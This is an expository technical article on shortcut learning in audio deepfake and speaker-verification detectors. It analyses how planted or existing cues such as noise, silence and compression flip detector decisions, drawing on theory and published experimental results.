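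But the theorem requires a training correlation below 1, and a planted cue that marks every file of one class and none of the other has a correlation of exactly 1. Li's equations can be extended to this case. When the cues never disagree in training, only the ridge penalty affects *v*, and the penalty is smallest when *v* is zero. The two cues therefore get equal weights, so they cancel in the reversed condition and every recording gets a score of exactly zero.

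A slight difference in the size of the cues breaks this tie. If the spurious cue takes the values +*B* and −*B* instead of +1 and −1, training gives the core and spurious cues weights in the ratio 1 to *B*. In the reversed condition, every margin is proportional to 1 − *B*². This is negative when *B* is 1.1, so the detector misclassifies every recording even though the core cue is perfect. The squared rule from the worked example applies here too, with the size of the cue in place of its separation.

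The penalty favours larger cues because a larger cue needs a smaller weight to produce the same margin. Either cue classifies all the training examples correctly, so the examples give no reason to choose the core cue.

### Why a few exceptions may not help

Real data sets often contain exceptions, such as cows photographed on sand. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers still rely on spurious cues when the core cue is perfect and easy to learn. They began with the same four combinations of cues as Li's first theorem. In that setting, the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, ignores the spurious cue completely as long as there are some exceptions.

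Real core features are less regular than a single two-valued cue. Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifying more images correctly took larger weights, possibly because larger samples contain more rare and difficult images. This creates what they call a geometric skew. A classifier that uses the spurious cue for most examples and core features only for the few exceptions needs smaller total weights than one that uses core features for everything.

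Let *q* be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. If the spurious cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between these bounds:

1 − 2√*q* ≤ *w*_S ≤ 1/*q* − 1

With *q* = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue lowers each margin by twice the weight, or at least 1.6. The training examples closest to the boundary have a margin of 1, so similar examples with a reversed cue would be misclassified. As exceptions become rarer, *q* approaches zero and the lower bound on the weight approaches 1.

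In one experiment, a neural network was trained on MNIST images with a second channel of faint pixels, each set to either 0 or 0.1. In the two training sets, each added pixel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time. In the test set, every added pixel indicated the wrong class, and the network's predictions flipped completely, giving 0% accuracy.

Many weak cues can act as one strong cue, even if each looks harmless when checked individually. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each of which is a poor cue. At 55% agreement, the average number of bright pixels differs between the classes by about 78, with a standard deviation of about 14 within each class. This separation of 5.6 standard deviations is enough for an EER of about 0.3%.

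### What happens during training

Training usually stops before a detector reaches its optimum, which gives the spurious cue a further advantage. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In Li's setting with a perfect core cue, the core weight and the spurious weight grow in the ratio 1 to ρ_train on the first step from zero. A strongly correlated spurious cue therefore gains almost as much weight as the core cue at the start.

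Later steps remove this early weight very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call the effect a statistical skew and solve a simple case exactly, using an exponential loss that behaves much like the logistic one. If the spurious cue agrees with the label in a share *p* of the training examples, then after training time *t*:

*w*_Z + *w*_S = ln(1 + 2*pt*)

*w*_Z − *w*_S = ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)

With *p* = 0.95, the spurious weight is 37% of the core weight at *t* = 100, 18% at *t* = 10,000 and 11% at *t* = 1,000,000. The ratio would reach zero only after infinite training. With *p* = 1, the two weights stay equal however long training continues, the same tie as in the extension of Li's model.

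To test the effect in a neural network, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST images and made two copies of each, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the images with the matching cue until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which enlarged the set from 60,000 to 330,000 images. Duplicates do not change which boundary fits the data best, so any difference in the result must come from the training process. The network trained on the larger set was more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

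In this simple model, the statistical skew does not flip predictions by itself, because the core feature keeps a larger weight than the spurious cue whenever there are exceptions to the cue. The skew matters more when the spurious cue is also large or easy to learn.

An easily learned cue can also suppress learning about other cues, an effect called gradient starvation. Under the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If white noise quickly gives every training recording a margin of 5, each recording then contributes about 1/75 as much as it did at a margin of zero, which leaves little signal for learning traces of synthesis. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) applies this account to images, where coarse patterns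 can dominate training before a network has learned fine detail.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied both the speed of learning and the final result. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. It can be split into patterns, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^−ηλ*t*, where η is the learning rate and *t* is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. In their model of clustered data, these large eigenvalues come from the clusters that contain most of the examples, where the shortcut works.

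The advantage can persist after training has converged. For a linear network and clusters at right angles, all with centres at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share π of the data has weight π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the average variance within clusters. A shortcut cluster with 47.5% of the data has 13 times the weight of a cluster of exceptions with 2.5% if the variance is 1, but only 1.4 times if the variance is 0.01. The imbalance matters most when examples within a group vary widely, as real recordings and photographs do.

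Lim and colleagues also considered penalizing large outputs, on the theory that classifiers use shortcuts to enlarge their margins. Even a very strong penalty did not remove the imbalance, so enlarging margins cannot be the only reason classifiers learn shortcuts.

### Simple cues and available cues

These linear models treat every cue as a direction in the data. Neural networks can also learn curved and broken boundaries, but they tend to learn simple ones first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if the cue has low values for one class and high values for the other, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

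Shah and colleagues trained several large image networks on pictures made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and the other showed a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Zeros always went with cars and ones with trucks, so either half revealed the class. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But when both halves were available, replacing the vehicles at random had no effect on the networks' scores, while replacing the digits at random left the scores unrelated to the class. Shah and colleagues did not reverse the digits, but if they had, a network that ignores the vehicles would have got almost every picture wrong.

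A second experiment showed that networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues would give higher accuracy. The simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other cues allowed 100% but needed a boundary with six pieces. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100%. With the simple cue present, they reached only 94–95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised that cue. The result held across different learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings.

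This bias may be less absolute than the first experiment suggests. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit and vehicle pictures with a spectral analysis that treats the top-ranked components as the most important features. With this approach, networks generally did attend to the vehicles.

Simplicity is one of several properties that make a cue easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. They generated artificial data that let them vary the two separately. The core cue predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut was less predictive, but they made it more available by making it larger relative to the core cue.

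One study compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, using a scale from −1 to 1 on which zero means no excess reliance on the shortcut. A network trained with a less predictive but more available shortcut scored 0.53, and the bias increased with the number of layers. In another test, a standard image network relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle over that of a small square, even when the square's colour was the better cue. Networks may use backgrounds partly because backgrounds often cover more pixels than the object.

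A theoretical analysis by Hermann and colleagues estimates roughly how much a cue's size can make up for lower predictivity. In a simplified network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the cue with the larger product of size and class separation has more influence. If two cues have predictivities of 90% and 85%, the less predictive one needs to be only about 1.24 times as large to have more influence. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact figure should not carry over to a real detector.

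Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, where Hermann and colleagues used cues that sometimes give the wrong answer. The pattern of errors then determines how much weight each cue deserves. When both cues predict every training label correctly, there are no errors to distinguish them, so the weight the model gives each cue depends on the cue's size or how easy it is to learn.

More training data would not necessarily change the outcome. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where the best model minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a simple shortcut is right 95% of the time and a perfect core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule becomes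 the better choice after roughly 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is also perfect in training, there are no errors to correct, so collecting more data helps only if the new data include exceptions to the shortcut.

The speech results fit an explanation based on availability. White noise and µ-law coding were equally predictive in training, and both flipped the Gaussian mixture model, but only noise flipped AASIST with RawBoost. A cue's availability must therefore depend on the detector's inputs and training as well as on the cue itself. But neither speech experiment measured availability directly, and the image studies do not show how to predict which planted cue will flip a given speech detector.

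## What the scores show that the error rate hides

An EER measures how far two sets of scores overlap, but not how they came to overlap. If it rises from 8% to 80%, the bona fide scores may have fallen, the spoof scores may have risen, or both. Shim and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the scores themselves. Sahidullah and colleagues later extended this regression to cues that experimenters cannot insert, such as a speaker's gender.

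### A regression on the scores

For each detector and intervention, the regression pools the test scores from the original condition, the two matched conditions and the two reversed ones. It predicts the score *s* of a recording as:

*s* = μ + *dy* + β_bona Δ_bona + β_spf Δ_spf + ε

- *y* is 1 for bona fide speech and 0 for a spoof.
- μ, the intercept, is the predicted score of a spoof in the original condition.
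- *d*, the class discrimination, is how much higher bona fide speech scores when the treatment plays no part.
- Δ_bona is 0 if the test recording had the same treatment as the bona fide training speech and 1 if it did not. Δ_spf makes the same comparison with the training spoofs.
- β_bona and β_spf are the changes in score that go with those two differences.
- ε is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

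Shim and colleagues call this a linear mixed-effects model, a type of regression that can include random differences between groups such as speakers. Its only random term is ε, so it works like an ordinary regression.

Suppose the bona fide recordings have noise in both training and testing. A bona fide test recording then resembles the bona fide training speech (Δ_bona = 0) but not the training spoofs (Δ_spf = 1), so its predicted score is μ + *d* + β_spf. For a clean test spoof the two values swap, and the prediction is μ + β_bona. Moving the noise to the test spoofs swaps them again:

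| Condition | Mean bona fide score | Mean spoof score | Gap between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | μ + *d* | μ | *d* |
| Matched | μ + *d* + β_spf | μ + β_bona | *d* + β_spf − β_bona |
| Reversed | μ + *d* + β_bona | μ + β_spf | *d* + β_bona − β_spf |

The two published coefficients have the same size and opposite signs, so Shim and colleagues report a single treatment effect, β*, with β_spf = β* and β_bona = −β*. The gap is then *d* + 2β* in the matched conditions and *d* − 2β* in the reversed ones. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the EER exceeds 50% exactly when the gap is negative, so the regression predicts a label flip in the reversed conditions when 2β* is greater than *d*.

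### Testing the rule

Neither paper checks this prediction against the error rates, but the published coefficients for the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) make the check possible. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from those coefficients and do not appear in either paper.

| Intervention | *d* | 2β* | *d* − 2β* | Measured EERs, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.287 | 1.026 | −0.739 | 99.99%, 97.85% |
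| White noise | 0.120 | 1.066 | −0.946 | 99.98%, 99.99% |
| Loudness normalisation | 0.806 | 0.004 | 0.802 | 8.44%, 9.00% |
| Non-speech zeroing | 0.243 | 0.682 | −0.439 | 81.67%, 90.53% |
| µ-law coding | 0.549 | 0.346 | 0.203 | 78.79%, 82.02% |

The rule is right for four interventions and wrong for µ-law coding, where it predicts a positive gap but the EER is about 80%.

The neural network results are not a fair test. Sahidullah and colleagues reprint the AASIST coefficients from the 2023 paper, which are for a detector trained without RawBoost, but report error rates for one trained with it. The 2023 error rates for both networks come from the duplicated column.

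### Why the rule fails for µ-law coding

The failure has more to do with how Shim and colleagues prepared the scores than with µ-law coding. Before fitting the regression, they standardised the scores separately in each condition, subtracting that condition's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the average score in every condition is zero. Bona fide recordings make up 10.3% of the test set, according to Wang and colleagues' counts, so a gap of *g* between the class means puts the bona fide mean at about 0.90*g* and the spoof mean at −0.10*g*. When the gap changes, the bona fide mean moves almost nine times as far as the spoof mean.

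The regression, however, gives both classes a shift of the same size, β*. Since about 90% of the recordings are spoofs, the estimate lies much closer to their small shift. For a least-squares fit to five conditions with the same test recordings, the algebra gives:

β* = 0.103 × 0.897 × (matched gap − reversed gap)

The matched and reversed gaps therefore differ by about 10.8β*, not the 4β* that the table of means implies. By the same algebra, *d* is the average gap over all five conditions rather than the gap in the original condition. As a check, the algebra gives a residual variance of 1 − 0.093*d*² − 0.8β*², which is within 0.001 of the published figure for all five GMM interventions.

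For µ-law coding, 10.8β* is 1.87 standard deviations. Loudness normalisation barely affects the GMM, so the average gap under that intervention, 0.81, is a reasonable estimate of the gap in the original condition. With that estimate, a matched gap of 1.42 and a reversed gap of −0.45 give the required average of 0.549 across the five µ-law gaps. The reversed gap would be negative for any positive original gap, so the coefficients predict a flip. For the other three interventions that flip the GMM, the same calculation gives reversed gaps between −1.7 and −2.9.

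β* can still rank interventions by how much the gap depends on them, with white noise first and loudness last. But comparing 2β* with *d* is not a reliable test for a flip when the regression uses scores standardised in this way.

Even a correct gap between means does not determine the EER. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, the GMM's original gap of about 0.8 would give an EER of 34%. The measured EER is 7.92%, probably because the GMM gives very different scores to different kinds of attack. A few attacks with extreme scores can increase the standard deviation, which shrinks the standardised gap, without changing the ranking of most recordings. In a separate regression on the GMM's scores for unaltered data, Sahidullah and colleagues estimated a variance of 8.57 between attack types, compared with 0.10 between speakers.

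### Which class moved

Standardisation also defeats the regression's original purpose. Once every condition has a mean of zero, the gap between the class means determines both of them. If noise lowered all the bona fide scores but not the spoof scores, the standardised result could look the same as if it had raised the spoof scores instead. Telling these cases apart would require putting all the conditions on one scale, for example by standardising every condition with the original condition's mean and standard deviation.

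A fixed threshold can also separate the effects on the two classes. Rubio and colleagues set a threshold on clean evaluation data and kept it fixed while they altered either the test spoofs alone or both classes. They measured a cost that combines misses and false alarms. Altering the spoofs alone can change only the false alarms, so any further change in cost when they altered both classes must come from the bona fide speech.

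One of the detectors combined XLS-R-300M, a large pretrained speech model, with the RawGAT-ST classifier, and was trained on ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost. Four seconds of digital silence at the start of the spoofs raised its cost by 63.73 times the clean value, and silence on both classes raised it by 63.07 times. Almost all the increase therefore came from spoofs whose scores had risen above the threshold. The ratios look dramatic because the clean cost was only 0.004, but the rise to about 0.26 is still large.

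Removing frequencies below 2 kHz had a different effect on a version whose pretrained part stayed frozen during training. The cost fell by 34% when Rubio and colleagues filtered only the spoofs, but rose by almost 16 times its clean value when they filtered both classes, because the detector rejected filtered bona fide speech. They attribute this to lost speech information rather than a shortcut, since the removed frequencies carry real evidence about the class.

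### Treating part of the test data

A cue in a real data set rarely marks every recording of one class and none of the other. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore treated different shares of the spoofed and bona fide test recordings, and plotted the EERs for a grid of combinations as heat maps. To limit computation, they used only three versions of the training data: untouched, with all the bona fide recordings treated, and with all the spoofs treated.

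With untouched training data, the EER depends mainly on the treated share of the bona fide test recordings for MP3 compression, noise and non-speech zeroing. The pattern is clearest for the GMM, whose EERs at the corners of the grid are:

| Intervention | No test files treated | Spoofs only | Bona fide only | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 7.92% | 4.01% | 61.26% | 44.83% |
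| White noise | 7.92% | 21.06% | 32.28% | 52.55% |
| Non-speech zeroing | 7.92% | 1.82% | 87.18% | 65.10% |

The regression predicts none of these changes. When the training data are untreated, a treated test file differs equally from both training classes, so +β* and −β* cancel and the gap stays at *d*. But treatment can hide evidence or interact with a difference that the benchmark already contains. Non-speech zeroing raises the GMM's EER to 87.18% even though nobody planted a cue in its training data.

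When one training class carries the cue, the EER for most interventions now rises diagonally across the heat map, from the matched corner to the reversed corner. Noise produces this pattern in both detectors, although AASIST with RawBoost is otherwise the less sensitive of the two.

An idealised detector shows why the pattern is diagonal. Suppose it learned from noisy spoofs and clean bona fide speech, and scores every noisy recording below every clean one. Within each group, it scores every spoof below every bona fide recording. If the test spoofs are clean and 30% of the bona fide recordings are noisy, those 30% score below every spoof and the other 70% score above every spoof. Any threshold among the spoof scores rejects 30% of the bona fide recordings, and one such threshold also gives a 30% false alarm rate, so the EER is 30%. The EER exceeds 50% only when more than half of the bona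 fide recordings are noisy.

If a share *p* of the test spoofs and a share *q* of the bona fide recordings are noisy, this detector's EER is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *p*. It is 0% in the matched corner, 100% in the reversed corner and 50% in the middle of the grid. It is also 0% when all or none of the test recordings are noisy, because the detector then ranks them by the core evidence alone. A detector that had learned only the noise would have an EER of 50% in those last two corners, so results there can show whether a detector still uses any core evidence after training on the planted cue.

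### Measuring cues already in the data

Some cues are already in the data before any experimenter changes it. To look for these, Sahidullah and colleagues trained a second classifier, called a nuisance classifier, on only one feature that should be irrelevant to the class. They tried two features, the estimated signal-to-noise ratio and the proportion of non-speech in a recording.

For each feature, one Gaussian mixture models its values in the bona fide training speech and another models its values in the training spoofs. The nuisance score of a test recording is the logarithm of the ratio of the bona fide likelihood to the spoof likelihood. A positive score means the feature looks more typical of bona fide speech, and zero means it looks equally typical of both classes. A data set's designer wants a classifier that uses this score to perform at chance, with an EER of 50%.

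On the original ASVspoof 2019 data, the equal error rate (EER) was 34.14% using the signal-to-noise ratio alone and 20.45% using the proportion of non-speech alone. The proportion of non-speech therefore separates the classes fairly well, even though it contains no information about the voice.

Sahidullah and colleagues nevertheless describe the signal-to-noise ratio as the stronger cue, because its class means are further apart (1.430 compared with 0.256). Those figures are not directly comparable, since the two scores have different spreads. Dividing by the standard deviations gives gaps of 1.08 and 0.64, which still favour the signal-to-noise ratio. If the scores were normally distributed, these gaps would give EERs of 29% and 38%, but the measured EERs are 34.14% and 20.45%. The measured EERs are the better guide because they depend on how the scores actually rank the recordings and don't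 assume a distribution shape.

Other evidence points to non-speech. Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network only on the length of the silence at the start of each recording, and it reached an EER of 15.12% on the evaluation set. Its EER on the development set was 31.09%, because fewer of the attacks there have a telltale length of silence. A developer who checked only the development set would have underestimated the cue. Rubio and colleagues compared eleven acoustic measures and found that those of non-speech separated the classes, while those of signal quality hardly did.

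The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. For non-speech, the divergence was lower in the 2021 evaluation data than in the 2019 evaluation data, and close to zero in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. The drop in ASVspoof 5 was deliberate. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) describe a processing pipeline that reduces class differences in peak amplitude, utterance length and the silence at either end. However, Rubio and colleagues found that the ASVspoof 5 training data still contain the differences in non-speech and energy. Adding these data to the 2019 training data made the cue stronger.

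The divergence does not show which class has the longer silences, so it would be equally high if bona fide recordings had the longer ones in training and the shorter ones in testing. That reversal would push a nuisance classifier's EER above 50%, because the classifier learns from the training data which class has the longer silences.

Whether a feature is a nuisance also depends on what it measures. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), an analysis of the 2021 challenge, treats the length of non-speech segments as an improper cue but leaves open whether detectors may use their contents. Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction. A synthesis system may fail to imitate the faint background sound of a real recording, and a detector can fairly use that failure. The proportion of non-speech measures length, so it is an improper cue under this distinction.

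### Do the detectors follow the cue?

Sahidullah and colleagues tested whether the main detectors use these cues by adding the nuisance score to a regression on those detectors' scores, this time with random effects for speakers and attack types.

For the GMM, a one-point rise in the non-speech nuisance score went with a rise of 3.78 in the scores of bona fide speech, while a one-point rise in the signal-to-noise ratio went with a fall of 0.38. For AASIST with RawBoost, the rise was 3.89 and the fall was 0.18. The non-speech scores vary less, but they still have the stronger association after adjusting for this. A change of one standard deviation in the non-speech score goes with a change of about 1.5 points in the GMM's score, compared with about 0.5 for the signal-to-noise ratio.

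Among spoofs, though, the non-speech effect is negative, at −2.67 for the GMM and −1.49 for AASIST. A detector that simply followed the cue would give higher scores to spoofs whose silence resembled that of bona fide speech, so this coefficient should be positive as well. The random effects may explain part of the discrepancy, because they absorb differences between attack types and leave only the variation within each type. These are also correlations in unaltered data, so other differences between the recordings may cause them.

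### Choosing the pairs in speaker verification

In speaker verification, too, experimenters cannot insert the cues, because they cannot change a speaker's gender or country while leaving the voice otherwise intact. They can, however, choose which pairs of recordings to compare. Each comparison is a trial, called a target trial if the speaker is the same in both recordings and a non-target trial if not.

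Sahidullah and colleagues used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. They trained a neural network called ECAPA on one part of it, VoxCeleb 2, to turn each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice. They then scored about 290,000 target trials and as many non-target trials from VoxCeleb 1 by the similarity of the two lists. Choosing different subsets of these trials gave the following EERs:

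| Non-target speakers | Target pairs from the same recording | Target pairs from different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Different gender and country | 0.11% | 0.69% |
| Different gender, same country | 0.13% | 0.83% |
| Same gender, different country | 0.24% | 1.59% |
| Same gender and country | 0.39% | 2.63% |

The EER rises 24-fold from the easiest selection to the hardest, with the same detector and the same audio. In the easiest selection, target pairs share a room and a microphone as well as a voice, while non-target pairs differ in recording, gender and country, so a detector could do well by comparing background sound. In the hardest selection, every pair spans two recordings and matches in gender and country, so none of these three factors distinguishes the classes.

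A regression on these scores gives an effect of 0.171 for sharing a recording, 0.009 for sharing a gender and 0.011 for sharing a country, compared with a gap of 0.534 due to the speaker's identity. Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that the recording matters most and that gender and country matter about equally. The error rates also show that the recording matters most, but they show a larger effect for gender than for country. For target pairs from different recordings, matching the non-target speakers by gender raises the EER from 0.69% to 1.59%, while matching them by country raises it only to 0.83%. The regression measures average scores, but at EERs around 1%, the errors come from unusually high non-target scores and unusually low target scores, which can change a lot while the averages barely move.

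The harder selections leave out cases that a bank's system will have to handle, such as impostors of a different gender and customers who always call from the same phone. Sahidullah and colleagues accept that trials should include such cases when the aim is to predict errors for a particular product, but argue that research on comparing voices needs trials without the helpful cues.

The hardest selection removes the three cues without reversing them. Reversing the recording cue would require target pairs from different recordings and non-target pairs from the same recording, such as two guests on one programme. No selection includes such non-target pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether a shared background would outweigh a difference in voice.

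## What a label flip proves, and what else can look like one

The matched and reversed conditions use the same trained detector and differ only in which test class carries the planted cue. If the detector's scores did not depend on the cue, the EER would stay at its usual level, well below 50%, when the cue moved. If the EER rises above 50%, the scores must depend on the cue strongly enough to outweigh the core evidence.

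This argument doesn't explain why the scores depend on the cue. A detector may give noisy speech low scores because its training spoofs were noisy, or because noise makes any speech look less genuine to it. Most interventions also change several things at once. MP3 compression, for example, removes high frequencies, adds rounding errors and can add a short silence at the start of a file. A flip shows that the detector responds to compression, but not which of these changes causes the response.

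### Testing a detector that never met the cue

An experimenter can find out what training contributed by running the same test on a detector trained on untouched recordings. Müller and Debus use this control in *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) to separate a learned cue from the general effect of altering the audio. Sahidullah and colleagues also tested detectors trained on untouched recordings. The table shows those EERs beside the reversed ones, in per cent.

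| Detector and intervention | Test spoofs treated, untouched training | Test spoofs treated, reversed | Test bona fide treated, untouched training | Test bona fide treated, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM, MP3 compression | 4.01 | 99.99 | 61.26 | 97.85 |
| GMM, white noise | 21.06 | 99.98 | 32.28 | 99.99 |
| GMM, non-speech zeroing | 1.82 | 81.67 | 87.18 | 90.53 |
| GMM, µ-law coding | 4.72 | 78.79 | 12.92 | 82.02 |
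| AASIST with RawBoost, MP3 compression | 1.62 | 35.96 | 3.96 | 36.03 |
| AASIST with RawBoost, white noise | 1.06 | 99.82 | 13.27 | 99.95 |
| AASIST with RawBoost, loudness normalisation | 1.52 | 7.79 | 2.38 | 9.88 |

The clearest case is AASIST with noise on the bona fide test recordings. Its EER is 13.27% after training on unaltered data and 99.95% after training with noisy spoofs. The test condition is the same, so the 87-point difference comes from training.

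Non-speech zeroing is the exception, because the planted cue raises the GMM's EER only from 87.18% to 90.53% when only the bona fide test recordings are zeroed. Zeroing the test spoofs gives much better evidence, since the EER rises from 1.82% after training on unmodified data to 81.67% in the reversed condition.

Training on treated audio might also prevent a detector from learning the core evidence properly. Sahidullah and colleagues tested this by treating both training classes and leaving the test data clean. With noise, the EER was 43.51% for the GMM and 3.50% for AASIST. Noisy training therefore brings the GMM close to chance but does not reverse its ranking.

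### How damaged audio can score below chance

Damage that hides the core evidence in both classes makes them harder to tell apart, so the EER should approach 50%. Damaging only one class moves its scores to wherever the detector places damaged audio, which may be beyond the other class's scores.

We can estimate how far each class moved from the GMM's results after untouched training. By the formula EER = Φ(−*d*/2), its original EER of 7.92% gives a separation *d* of 2.8 standard deviations. When only the spoofs are MP3-compressed, the separation grows to 3.5, so the spoof scores fell by about 0.7. When only the bona fide speech is compressed, the separation drops to −0.6, so the bona fide scores fell by 3.4. We can predict the EER when both test classes are compressed by adding the two changes in separation.

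| Intervention | Movement of spoof scores | Movement of bona fide scores | Predicted EER, both treated | Measured EER, both treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | −0.7 | −3.4 | 48% | 44.83% |
| White noise | +1.2 | −1.9 | 56% | 52.55% |
| Non-speech zeroing | −1.4 | −5.1 | 67% | 65.10% |
| µ-law coding | −0.5 | −0.6 | 8% | 8.30% |

The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and ignores any change in that width. Its predictions are still within about 3.5 points of the measured EERs, which it did not use.

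Noise moves the scores of the two classes towards each other, as expected if it hides the evidence. The other three interventions lower the scores of both classes. With µ-law coding, the scores fall by nearly the same amount, so the effects cancel when both classes are treated. Zeroing lowers the bona fide scores almost four times as much as the spoof scores, probably because bona fide recordings have more silence to blank. This difference is why the GMM does worse than chance even when both classes are zeroed.

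It is harder to determine why zeroing lowers the scores at all. The GMM may have learned from the untouched benchmark to associate very quiet or blank non-speech with spoofs, in which case zeroing activates a spurious cue already in the data. That cue would have to be in the content of the silences, because zeroing doesn't change their length.

Alternatively, the zeros may resemble nothing in the training data. The GMM still classifies them by which of its two models fits better, and the spoof model, which covers six synthesis systems, may fit unfamiliar sounds slightly less badly. The lower scores under MP3 compression and µ-law coding support this explanation, as does the finding in *Beyond Silence* that detectors trained on untouched data tend to classify degraded audio as fake.

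The fully treated condition does not show which of the two explanations is right. Zeroing all the training and test recordings lowers the EER from 65.10% to 31.79%, but it both exposes the GMM to zeros during training and weakens any link between zeros and spoofs. A better control would replace the non-speech in every training recording with the same kind of background sound and include no zeros. The experimenter would then zero an equal number of frames in each test recording. If the bona fide scores still fell below the spoof scores, the cause would be a general reaction to zeros; otherwise, the GMM must have learned the cue from the original silences.

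AASIST with RawBoost has an EER of 1.82% when the bona fide test recordings are zeroed, so the intervention leaves enough evidence to classify the recordings. The GMM's flip therefore reflects how it uses that evidence.

### A planted cue is not evidence about the original data

A flip with planted noise shows that a detector will learn a noise cue if the training data contain one, but not that the original data contain one. Shim and colleagues note that their interventions have similar effects on different detectors and take this as a sign of potential bias in the data. But they created the bias themselves, so the agreement mainly shows that the detectors are susceptible to the same cues.

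A claim about the original benchmark holds only if the cue differs between the classes in the unmodified training data and a detector trained on those data responds to changes in the cue at test time. Silence in ASVspoof 2019 meets both requirements better than noise does, judging by the nuisance classifier's results and the padding experiments described below.

### Reliance without a flip

A detector can rely heavily on a cue without its EER reaching 50%. With reversed MP3 compression, AASIST with RawBoost has an EER of about 36%, while the same detector trained on unmodified data has EERs of 1.62% and 3.96% on the same test audio. The first detector learned the compression cue in training, but its core evidence was strong enough for it to classify most recordings correctly.

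Counting only flips would miss this effect and the smaller effect of loudness normalisation. Comparison with untouched training is more sensitive, but it can also miss some reliance on a cue. If the core evidence is perfect, a reversed cue may only bring correct scores closer to the threshold, as in Li's first theorem.

A test can also miss a classifier's reliance on a cue if the cue it uses is too weak. Passing a test with one cue does not show that the classifier ignores other cues.

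### A causal graph for shortcuts and domain shift

Rubio and colleagues use a causal graph to separate shortcut learning from ordinary domain shift. The graph starts with the mechanism *M* that produced a recording, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. *M* determines the true class *S* and leaves both the traces of synthesis itself (*Z*) and the side effects of a particular production pipeline (*C*_d) in the waveform. Outside conditions such as telephone codecs (*C*_i) also affect the waveform but have no link to *M*. The detector turns the waveform into an internal representation *Ẑ*, from which it computes a verdict. Ideally, the representation would satisfy

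*Ẑ* ⫫ (*C*_d, *C*_i) | *Z*

which means that once *Z* is known, the representation carries no further information about the pipeline or the outside conditions.

In these terms, domain shift is a change in the distribution of *C*_i, while a shortcut fails when P(*C*_d | *S*) changes. Reversing a planted cue resembles an extreme change in P(*C*_d | *S*).

Rubio and colleagues expect domain shift to affect different detectors to a similar extent, because it does not depend on what the training data linked to the label. Shortcut failure should affect some detectors much more than others. With the GSM telephone codec, the cost of errors rose by 81% for a detector trained with RawBoost and by 68% for one trained with a broader set of distortions. Added silence, by contrast, affected the two detectors very differently.

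This framework's definition of a shortcut covers more than the cues a detector relies on. A representation may encode the length of a silence while the detector's final layer ignores it. Rubio and colleagues compared the representations of 2,000 recordings before and after adding silence, and called the resulting shift definitive proof of a shortcut. The shift proves that the representation is sensitive to silence, but only a change in the scores or verdicts shows that the detector uses it.

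### Padding, filtering and noise

Rubio and colleagues tested five versions of their detector. They added four seconds of digital silence or white noise at the beginning or end of a recording, removed bands of frequencies, and added noise throughout. Because the detectors' costs on clean recordings differ so much, the table below converts some of the published ratios back into costs. Both detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, without freezing the pretrained part.

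| Change to the ASVspoof 2019 test data | RawBoost | Broader augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Silence at the start, spoofs only | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Silence at the start, both classes | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Silence at the end, spoofs only | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| White noise at the start, spoofs only | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed, both classes | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Noise at 5 decibels throughout, both classes | 0.02 | 0.43 |

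Ratios exaggerate the gap between the two detectors. Silence at the start of the spoofs raises the RawBoost detector's cost more than 60-fold and the other detector's by 49%, but the absolute increases are about 0.26 and 0.10. The RawBoost detector is still more sensitive to silence, but its increase is less than three times the other detector's, and its final cost is slightly lower than the other's.

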